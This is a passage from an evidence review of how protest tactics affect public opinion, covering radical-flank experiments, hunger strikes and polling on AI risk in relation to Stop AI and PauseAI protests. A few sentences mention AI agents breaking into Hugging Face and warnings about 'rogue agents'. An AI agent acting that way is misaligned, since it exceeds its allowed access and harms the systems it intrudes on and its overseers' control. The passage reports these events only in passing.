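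| | Other group is peaceful | Other group uses radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for that other group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for the moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for the moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderates' gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Whether a movement should accept that trade depends on which group does the work that needs public support. The trade might be a good one if moderates do the lobbying and radicals never expect to be popular.

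Simpson and colleagues also varied the other group's goals. An animal rights group that wanted to end all use of animals was much less popular than one that wanted kinder farms, but its extreme goal, unlike extreme tactics, did almost nothing to help the moderates. By this reasoning, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would make the group less popular without helping PauseAI, and only its blockades could make PauseAI look moderate by comparison.

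The experimental conditions favoured this result, as Simpson and colleagues admit. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice. If more time had passed between the two readings, a bad impression of the radicals might have worsened people's view of the moderates. A movement's opponents also often try to persuade people that its radicals and moderates are really one group, but nobody did this in the experiments.

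Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people read invented newspaper articles about a campaign against a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, and 455 read articles about an American campaign against fracking. In the British case, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the American case, it only lowered support for the radicals, and sympathisers reacted most strongly to the tactics. Fuller and colleagues found no gain for moderate climate groups.

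Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect during a real protest. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, more strongly (*p* = 0.004) and to identify with it more (*p* = 0.007), results that would rarely arise by chance.

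The study could not rule out other causes, though. Support for climate policies also rose between the surveys, and *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, an early account of the research, attributes that rise largely to news about COP27, the United Nations climate summit held at the same time. The summit might also explain some of the gain for Friends of the Earth. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit, and the summit alone could have made them more supportive of an environmental charity. Berglund and colleagues say that surveys around real events have supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

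*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It covers two German groups: Fridays for Future, which grew out of school strikes and mostly holds authorised marches, and Last Generation, which blocked roads without notice. The researchers used an AI model, checked against human readers, to judge how favourable 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments were. Because Fridays for Future's reputation would have changed over time anyway, they compared what followed coverage of Last Generation with what followed coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

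In the short term, coverage of Last Generation, the more radical group, did not make articles about Fridays for Future more favourable. Those articles became less favourable after heavy coverage of Fridays for Future itself, perhaps from fatigue. This was the main reason that, for every ten extra articles in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable article about Fridays for Future were 20% higher if the ten had been about Last Generation rather than Fridays for Future.

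On the left-leaning *Zeit*, ten more articles about Last Generation raised the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7%, while on the right-leaning *Welt* the same increase lowered the odds by 5%. Neither the comments nor the articles in either newspaper showed a lasting gain, and support on *Zeit* rose more slowly in the long run after coverage of Last Generation. People who comment on news sites are not typical citizens, so the comments are better evidence of how committed readers react than of what the public thinks.

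### Opinion after real protests

The largest study of how real protests affect concern about an issue is Brehm and Gruhl's *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (2024). It used 24,535 observations from a German survey that interviews people on different days, comparing answers from before and after climate protests. Concern rose by 1.2 percentage points on average in the fortnight after a protest. It rose most where it had been low, and no group became significantly less concerned. Legal marches and civil disobedience both raised concern, with no statistically significant difference between them, according to Hertie School's *Climate protests increase concern about climate change in Germany*.

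A rise of 1.2 points is small, but the average includes many people who probably never noticed the protests. The method, however, works only if nothing else that affects opinion coincides with the protests, and Streyczek (2025) found reason to doubt that. Worry about the environment and support for the Green Party rose one or two days *before* protests and fell over the next three days. Publicity for a coming protest might cause this, or activists might pick days when the climate is already in the news. Streyczek found no significant effect of the protests themselves, though his estimates were imprecise because few interviews fell close to a protest.

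Reactions can also change over several months. In April 2023, activists from Animal Rising ran onto the course at the Grand National, Britain's best-known horse race, and delayed the start. According to Social Change Lab's *Animal Rising's Grand National Protest*, people who had heard more about the protest said they thought more about animal welfare, and sign-ups and donations to the group jumped. But some attitudes got worse, and people were less likely to agree that society has a broken relationship with animals.

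Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, tracked opinion for six months after a protest at a horse race and found that the backlash faded and attitudes became more positive. The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* overstated this result as proof that backlash does not last. The study covered only one protest, and opinion may have changed for unrelated reasons. Animal Charity Evaluators' evidence review, *Better for Animals*, rates protest as promising for media attention and for mobilising existing supporters, but finds too little evidence that it reliably improves public opinion in the long run.

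Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines how Black-led protests in the United States during the 1960s and early 1970s affected votes rather than survey answers. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6 to 2.5% higher, according to PoliSciData. Violent protests in 1968 probably shifted 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have decided that year's election. Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of violence from the conditions that caused it, because rain makes riots less likely but has no other obvious effect on how people vote.

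The protests seem to have changed opinion through news coverage. Wasow said in Science News' *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism* that a nonviolent protest predicted a front-page headline about civil rights the next day, whereas a violent one predicted a headline with a word like "riot". As protests grew, more Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem, but after violence they worried about crime instead.

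The nonviolent protests worked best when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. Nothing like that has happened at AI companies, and photographs of orderly arrests at OpenAI's door can't be expected to shock anyone the way photographs from Birmingham did in 1963. The political scientist Ryan Enos also urged caution in Stanford Social Innovation Review about applying the results today, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and happened when racial tension was near its peak.

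### Why experiments and field studies disagree

In a critique headed *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Ozden argues that Feinberg and colleagues removed the main advantage of extreme protest by showing every participant a protest. Outside an experiment, most people hear nothing about most protests, and disruption is one of the few ways a small group can get noticed. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a lawful gathering in London that was hundreds of times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but the press gave more coverage to Just Stop Oil's small disruptions that month.

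Suppose a peaceful march reaches 2% of the public and raises support for the cause by 5 points among those people, while a blockade reaches 60% and raises support by only 1 point among them. Average support in the whole population rises by 0.1 points after the march and by 0.6 after the blockade, so the blockade helps the cause more even though it is less persuasive. But if the blockade instead lowers support by 1 point among the people it reaches, average support falls by 0.6 points, a larger loss than if fewer people had heard about it.

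Ozden's argument therefore works only if hearing about a blockade is better for the cause than hearing nothing. An experiment that compares a blockade with a march cannot show whether this is true, since hearing about the blockade might be worse than hearing about the march and still be better than hearing nothing. Fuller and colleagues used a control condition and found a loss relative to it, which suggests the immediate effect can be negative. Nylund's results suggest it can be close to zero.

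Results also depend on when people are asked. Experimenters usually ask people about a group they have never heard of, minutes after describing something annoying that it did. Mayrhofer and colleagues think such studies capture first reactions, while field studies include people who have heard about the activists for months and may have got used to them. In *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, Social Change Lab reported that disruptive tactics did short-term harm in its own experiments, but warned against treating this result as a forecast of long-term opinion.

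Nobody knows how small effects add up. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a British study, measured how reading one news article affected people. The effects were weak, and the study could not determine whether they would accumulate over hundreds of articles or whether each would fade before the next article arrived. It did not cover television or social media, where many people see protests.

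Field studies have the opposite problem, since they can miss real effects. If a tenth of the public hears about a blockade and their support falls by 5 points, average support falls by only half a point. Two separate polls of 1,400 people each could easily miss a change of 3 points. Finding "no backlash" in a survey after a little-known protest is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The evidence is stronger for Just Stop Oil, because most people had heard of it and climate concern still didn't fall.

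Experiments and field studies also tend to measure different outcomes. In experiments, disruptive protest most clearly harms the protesters' popularity, while field studies more often measure concern for the issue. Just Stop Oil's record is consistent with both, since the public disliked the group but kept worrying about the climate.

### Hunger strikes

Researchers know much less about how the public reacts to hunger strikes. The results on blockades don't transfer easily, because someone who refuses food blocks nobody's way and mainly harms themselves. Feinberg and colleagues found that people turned away from protesters whose actions they thought immoral, but it is unclear whether people would judge a fast immoral, since some might see it as emotional blackmail and others as courage.

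Most of the research on hunger strikes concerns prisons. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, about a collective hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany, reports a lack of research on such strikes in public places. It notes that strikers outside prison can leave at any time and choose a doctor they trust. *Starving for Change*, by Stephen Scanlan, Laurie Cooper Stoll and Kimberly Lumm (2008), examines press reports of hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004. Press reports can show who strikes and what they want, but they are a poor basis for a success rate because newspapers are more likely to cover strikes that last, end in a death or succeed.

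Prisoners on hunger strike have often won concessions because their jailers were responsible for them. According to *Forced to Live*, the authorities released some suffragettes and Irish republicans early in the twentieth century because doctors feared manslaughter charges if a prisoner died and because force-feeding disrupted the prison. Concessions did not always last. At Guantánamo Bay in 2005, an American colonel agreed to hunger strikers' requests, but a general overruled him. Anthropic would not face manslaughter charges or the disruption of force-feeding if Callender fell ill outside its offices.

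During the Irish hunger strike of 1981, Bobby Sands won a seat in the British Parliament while fasting, and he died after 66 days without food. A large nationalist community already shared his cause and supported him, so the vote is better evidence that a hunger strike can rally sympathisers than that it can convert opponents. The government did not give in during the strike, but after it ended, it granted some of the prisoners' demands, including the right to wear their own clothes.

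Some hunger strikers outside prison have won too. In August 2011 the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare fasted in Delhi for a stronger anti-corruption law, surrounded by huge crowds, and stopped after nearly two weeks when Parliament backed his main demands in principle. A 2021 hunger strike in Berlin is a closer comparison with the AI strikes. Several young climate activists stopped eating a few weeks before Germany's general election and asked the candidates for chancellor for a public conversation. Two of the activists eventually refused liquids as well. Olaf Scholz agreed to talk to them after the election and did so that November. Some of the strikers later founded Last Generation.

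Reichstadter's request to Amodei was almost identical, but he got nothing, probably because his target was different. A candidate days before an election has a strong reason to avoid a death outside his office and can easily agree to talk to young voters. A chief executive doesn't need votes. People also remember the other strikes because the strikers won something, so those cases don't show that hunger strikes usually work.

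The evidence about people who meet strikers in person is slightly better. *Between Sympathy, Fascination, and Powerlessness* reports group discussions with health workers who monitored a hunger strike by undocumented migrants. The workers described curiosity and political sympathy, and they disagreed about whether the strikers wanted to live. They had chosen to help, so they were probably sympathetic from the start, and the DeepMind employees who stopped to talk to Trazzi probably were too. A useful experiment would give separate groups the same warning about AI, from either a marcher, someone who had chained a door, or someone on the tenth day of a fast, then ask how credible the warning was and whether they would sign a petition.

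### Which results might apply to AI

Climate change is an old issue, and most people have an opinion on it. In Berglund and colleagues' survey, 82% agreed that it was important, so Just Stop Oil had little room to raise concern further. Extinction from AI is a newer idea, so protesters have more room to raise concern about it. Brehm and Gruhl found that concern rose most where it had been lowest, and Feinberg and colleagues suggested that a little-known movement might start with more extreme actions and become moderate later to keep its support.

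The main reason not to take comfort from Just Stop Oil's record is that protest on a new issue carries a greater risk of a bad first impression. People who already worry about the climate can dislike Just Stop Oil without changing their minds, but people who first hear about AI extinction from a protester padlocking a door have no earlier opinion to fall back on. The laboratory experiments with invented groups, which found evidence of harm to the cause, may therefore be a better guide for AI than for climate.

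AI protests are small, which limits both their benefit and their harm. Just Stop Oil was small too, but it got newspaper coverage by choosing targets such as Wimbledon and a Van Gogh painting. Few people outside San Francisco would have heard about a closed office with a chain on its door, so the main effects were probably on the activists, the company and the courts. Small numbers can also hurt a group that does get press coverage. Berglund and colleagues think that Just Stop Oil's few members made it easier for opponents to portray it as a fringe group, and Stop AI had only five people at the doors in February 2025.

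AI activists have mostly targeted companies, whereas the M25 blockade stranded ordinary drivers. People may forgive a blockade more easily if it inconveniences only the company's staff, because Feinberg and colleagues found that perceived harm and disruption to others drive the reaction. The direct evidence is weak. Simpson and colleagues' animal rights experiment combined blocked office entrances with blood-soaked trucks and calls for violence, so it can't isolate the effect of blocking entrances.

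Sympathy for the target also affects press coverage. While the *Daily Mail* was calling Just Stop Oil's members "eco-zealots", it described a man who sawed down cameras enforcing a London pollution charge as a "masked maverick". Berglund and colleagues conclude that the newspaper objected to the climate cause more than to law-breaking. A blockade of an unpopular AI company might get more favourable coverage than a motorway blockade, even from newspapers that dislike protest.

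The radical flank effect depends on people knowing of a moderate group they can support instead. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, so people who heard about the blockade could think of a reasonable alternative. In the experiments, participants read a description of the moderate group just after one of the radical group. A person who hears about Stop AI's sit-in may never have heard of PauseAI, and so have no moderate group to compare it with. Any benefit may go to whichever moderate voice that person does know, perhaps a politician who wants AI regulated.

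People who have heard of both groups might not tell them apart. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, or even turn into harm, if opponents convince the public that moderates and radicals are the same people. PauseAI already runs that risk, because journalists grouped it with Stop AI after the firebombing of Altman's home. PauseAI US publicly insists that it has never worked with Stop AI, and Simpson and colleagues think this kind of separation could strengthen the contrast between the groups.

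## What the AI protests have done to public views

Nobody appears to have published a poll or an experiment that isolates the effect of protests against AI companies on public opinion. But pollsters have repeated several questions about AI since 2023, when PauseAI held its first protest. Many Americans were already worried about AI that year. Fear of extinction, worry about jobs and support for regulation have since followed different trends, so a rise in one doesn't necessarily mean a rise in the others.

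### Fear of extinction

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In its largest poll, YouGov (2023) found that 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. The table shows the sum of those two percentages.

| Date of poll | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
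|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Public concern about AI fell during the period when PauseAI began marching and Stop AI first blocked OpenAI's doors, then recovered quickly, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). Hunger strikes cannot explain the recovery because the first ones did not begin until September. The earlier fall does not prove that protests put people off, since few people had heard of either group. People who follow the subject may also react differently from everyone else. In the 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*.

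By September 2026, worry about AI ending humanity depended heavily on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. The national figure is probably above its 2023 level, unless moderates have become much less worried.

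Other polls that month used different questions and found higher numbers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in total.

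In a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

*Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that YouGov's question about how concerned people are is ambiguous. One person may answer according to how likely they think extinction is, and another according to how terrible it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably say they are very concerned, so the 73% figure doesn't measure the share of Americans who expect AI to kill them.

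### Jobs and regulation

The share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours to AI was 35% in both July 2023 and June 2025, according to YouGov. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, although fear of extinction by AI rose in the first half of 2025.

Worry about jobs and support for regulation have both increased since then. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) both repeat questions from earlier years. In about March 2025, YouGov asked how much AI should be regulated (*Artificial Intelligence*), and it asked again a year later in a poll of 1,099 adults (*AI*, 2026).

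| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI may make my job obsolete: very or somewhat concerned, employed adults (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
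| AI should be much more regulated (YouGov) | 41% (about March 2025) | 48% (April 2026) |

The general mood has changed much less. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026. The biggest jump followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and PauseAI only began protesting in May 2023. Although the overall share was the same in 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 among conservative Republicans over that period.

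Most Americans now want AI development to slow down, but few want the permanent ban that Stop AI demands. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% thought American companies should slow down and 30% thought they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The second option is close to PauseAI's demand and well short of a permanent ban. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured carrying on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to stay ahead of China.

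### The nearest thing to a test

*Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023) noted that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests work, and drew instead on European protests against genetically modified crops in the 1990s. There is still no significant research on this, but some newer studies address closely related questions.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. The audience had chosen to come and was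 already unusually worried, and the study had no comparison group. It suggests that a long explanation can change the views of people who are willing to listen, but most people who hear of a blockade see only a headline and a photograph.

Warnings about extinction may also do little to make people act. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on LessWrong. Social Change Lab also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, as Transformer reported from the London march that February, so the harm that most alarms people may not be the one that most moves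 them to act.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that people push away thoughts of their own death, and that there was little strong evidence that years of prominent warnings had increased public interest in regulation. It came out in November 2025, before most of the increases in the table above. The trial also tested what people read, not who was warning them, so the same message might work better or worse coming from a hunger striker.

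The LessWrong post supports its case by comparing PauseAI's London march, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less time than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

The best evidence on American opinion during the protests comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026. The first round ran from 17 February to 20 March and the second from 16 June to 19 July. In between, an attacker firebombed Altman's home and a jury convicted Kaufmyn. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports these changes:

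| View | February–March | June–July | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

General views of AI did not change by more than chance could explain, while opposition to data centres rose sharply. The firebombing and the trial do not seem to have caused a large shift for or against AI. But Annenberg did not ask about extinction, the protests or the attack, and its confidence intervals are wide enough that it could have missed a change of several points.

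### Who heard about the protests

The hunger strikes of September 2025 reached readers well beyond San Francisco through outlets such as The Verge and Dazed. Kaufmyn's jailing in August 2026 drew wider coverage than her trial had. The Guardian reported on it, and Democracy Now!, an American news programme, broadcast an interview recorded in the jail. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, Khan (2026) condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights group.

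Foreign coverage can look broader than it is because outlets copy one another. In November 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on Callender's hunger strike in *要求遏制 AI 发展脚步* (roughly, "calling for a brake on AI"), which summarised an article in Tom's Hardware.

Stop AI drew small crowds at home. About 20 members and one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, though Kaufmyn said that "a lot of people" were probably watching a livestream. About 20 people also came to the press conference after her sentencing. Gazetteer SF described the group's online presence as meagre and its organisers as hard to reach. The group had received publicity in bursts, mostly from a few members' more dramatic protests.

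The hunger strikes and the jail term drew much more attention than the blockades. This fits what activists say about sacrifice. It also means that most people who have heard of Stop AI have probably heard about someone being penalized for a protest months earlier.

Coverage varied in how well it explained the protesters' reasons. Gazetteer SF called Reichstadter's statements outside City Hall "boilerplate" and noted that he was close to tears. Its story on the sentencing described Kaufmyn's black coat, red dress and red sandals. Neither article explained why anyone thinks AI might kill people. Morgan introduced Reichstadter through his earlier protests for other causes, which encourages readers to see him as a habitual protester.

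Other reporters did better. Futurism quoted Trazzi's worry that AI able to improve itself could cause extinction, but when it looked back at Reichstadter's strike, it suggested that this "may be beside the point" because the military was already using AI to pick targets. Tom's Hardware explained recursive self-improvement and the case for a treaty, though in a fairly mocking article. IT之家 defined recursive self-improvement more carefully.

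Democracy Now! gave the fullest explanation, though most of it came from Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who had not protested. In her recording, Kaufmyn moved quickly from extinction to present harms and claimed that technology executives expect to upload themselves and become immortal. Leahy then explained at length why engineers do not understand the systems they build and why superintelligence would be hard to control. Kaufmyn's jail term gave the programme an occasion to air that argument, but it might have invited Leahy anyway, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

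Nobody has measured how many people saw the protests or the coverage of them. Counting articles can't give that number, because people who read one often read several, and most people read none.

### Why the polls would miss a small effect

If 5% of American adults hear about a protest, and the share of them who become more worried exceeds the share who become less worried by 10 percentage points, the national figure moves by 0.05 × 0.10, or half a percentage point.

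To detect a change of size *d* between two polls, a pollster needs roughly this many people in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share of people who give a particular answer. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of reporting a change that did not happen, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one of size *d*. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.005, *n* is about 157,000. Even two polls as large as YouGov's in April 2023, with 20,810 people each, would reliably detect only changes of about 1.4 points. If a protest changed opinion by half a point, two polls of 1,100 people each would find a significant change about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the protest had no effect.

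A shift in public opinion too small for polls to detect could still matter. Half a percentage point is about 1.3 million American adults, which would be a remarkable result for a five-person sit-in. Opinion could also have shifted against the protesters by the same amount, and that would be just as hard to detect.

If 40% of adults heard about a protest and the same net 10% of them changed their minds, opinion would shift by four points, which two polls of about 2,450 people each could detect. So the polls are evidence against a large effect from a widely known protest. A pollster could cheaply find out whether the AI protests are nearly that well known by asking people whether they have heard of Stop AI.

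The hunger strikes probably did not cause the drop in optimism about AI between two YouGov polls taken before and after them. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in August 2025 that 32% of 1,122 adults expected AI to have positive effects on society. Its *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found in January 2026 that 26% of 1,133 did. The six-point drop passes the usual significance test, so an activist could easily present it as proof that the strikes worked. But YouGov had also measured 26% in June 2025, before the strikes, so the August reading was probably just high.

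### Other reasons for rising concern

Even a poll of 157,000 people would show only that opinion had changed, not what caused the change. Much bigger events than the protests took place in the same months, and concern rose most clearly around those events.

The break-ins by AI agents are an obvious possible explanation for public concern about AI, and Quinnipiac introduced its September 2026 results by referring to recent warnings about rogue agents. But 52% of the people it polled were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, against 33% who were more concerned about agents acting on their own. The break-ins therefore cannot fully explain the concern, at least in the larger group.

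Warnings from inside the industry came at almost the same time as the September polls. When Politico ran its poll, Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with his prediction, and Amodei had called for a slower pace. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of such warnings. People may find a warning more convincing when it comes from somebody who profits from the technology or has just given up a job over it. Many would hardly think of Coxon as a protester, although he later spoke at the rally outside Anthropic.

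Fear for jobs seems to affect people's views of AI generally. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. It did not test which opinion came first, so dislike of AI could instead lead people to expect job losses.

Data centres have produced the most organised opposition. According to the LessWrong post, more than 800 community groups in 49 states are campaigning against them, mainly over water, electricity bills and noise. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* also reports an Associated Press poll in which about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres. Annenberg's 12-point rise in four months shows how fast opinion can move when a project has a specific site, goes to a planning vote and affects people nearby.

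Party politics probably explains why concern has risen on one side. Democrats used to worry less about AI than Republicans did. Since then President Trump has championed the industry, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A protest could also have moved only liberals, so the split does not rule out an effect, but a protest would have to be improbably well known to produce a rise of 19 points.

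### Activists and critics against the evidence

Stop AI's organiser hoped that blockades would recruit people who already wanted AI regulated. But the group's events still drew about 20 people in 2026, even though more of the public wanted strong regulation by then. PauseAI recruited far more people without blockades, helped by bad news about AI.

Jain's poll gives the activists a better argument. If 27% of voters think extinction is likely and only 6% treat AI as a top issue, the movement mainly needs to make people care about something many of them already believe. Dramatic protest is better at attracting attention than at changing minds, as Just Stop Oil found. But in June 2026, after activists had spent nearly two years blocking doors and refusing food, very few voters ranked AI as a priority. That share may have risen after the warnings of September.

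There has been no large public backlash against the cause, though critics feared that blockades would turn people against it. Support for regulation has risen since the first blockade, and fear of extinction was no lower in June 2025 than in late 2023. A small backlash could easily have gone unnoticed. Some critics worried more about engineers and officials than about the general public, and national polls do not measure those groups.

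The fear of polarisation looks more accurate. Views on AI have become much more partisan, though politicians are a more likely cause than a few arrests in San Francisco. Marches might add a little to the split when their speakers call for an end to ICE as well as to superintelligence, because a conservative who fears extinction from AI would feel out of place there.

Activists and critics both tend to overstate the protests' effect on public views. Trazzi's supporters cannot show that his fast helped prepare the public for Amodei's essay, and Samin cannot show that the fast made people see campaigners as cranks.

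### A study that would answer the question

An experiment comparing the same warning from different messengers would need six groups, drawn at random from a national sample. Five groups would each read the warning in a different news story, about a lawful march, a blockade, a hunger strike, a jail sentence or a former employee. The sixth would read nothing, which would meet Ozden's objection to earlier experiments. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two groups would take about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 9,400 in total.

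The researchers should ask people how likely they think extinction is, whether they support a treaty, what they think of the protesters and how AI ranks among the issues they vote on. They should also offer a real petition to sign. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

A second survey would measure how many people have heard of each protest. It should also ask about an invented protest, because some people claim to remember things that never happened. Multiplying the share of people who had really heard of a protest by the effect found in the experiment would give a rough estimate of the national shift in views, which a pair of ordinary polls could not detect.

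The estimate would need checking against a real protest, and organisers could help. Stop the AI Race held rallies in about twenty cities on 14 November 2026. If it had listed forty possible cities and chosen twenty at random, researchers could have compared opinion in the two groups before and after the rallies, without worrying that the organisers had picked places where people were already alarmed.

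Interviewing the same people twice would reduce the sample needed to detect a shift in opinion. Annenberg kept 93% of its panel between rounds, and the correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64. At that correlation, detecting a half-point shift would take 57,000 people interviewed twice, instead of 157,000 in each of two separate polls. That is still far too many for a national survey. In a city where 40% of adults heard about the rally, about 880 people would be enough if a net 10% of those who heard about it changed their minds.
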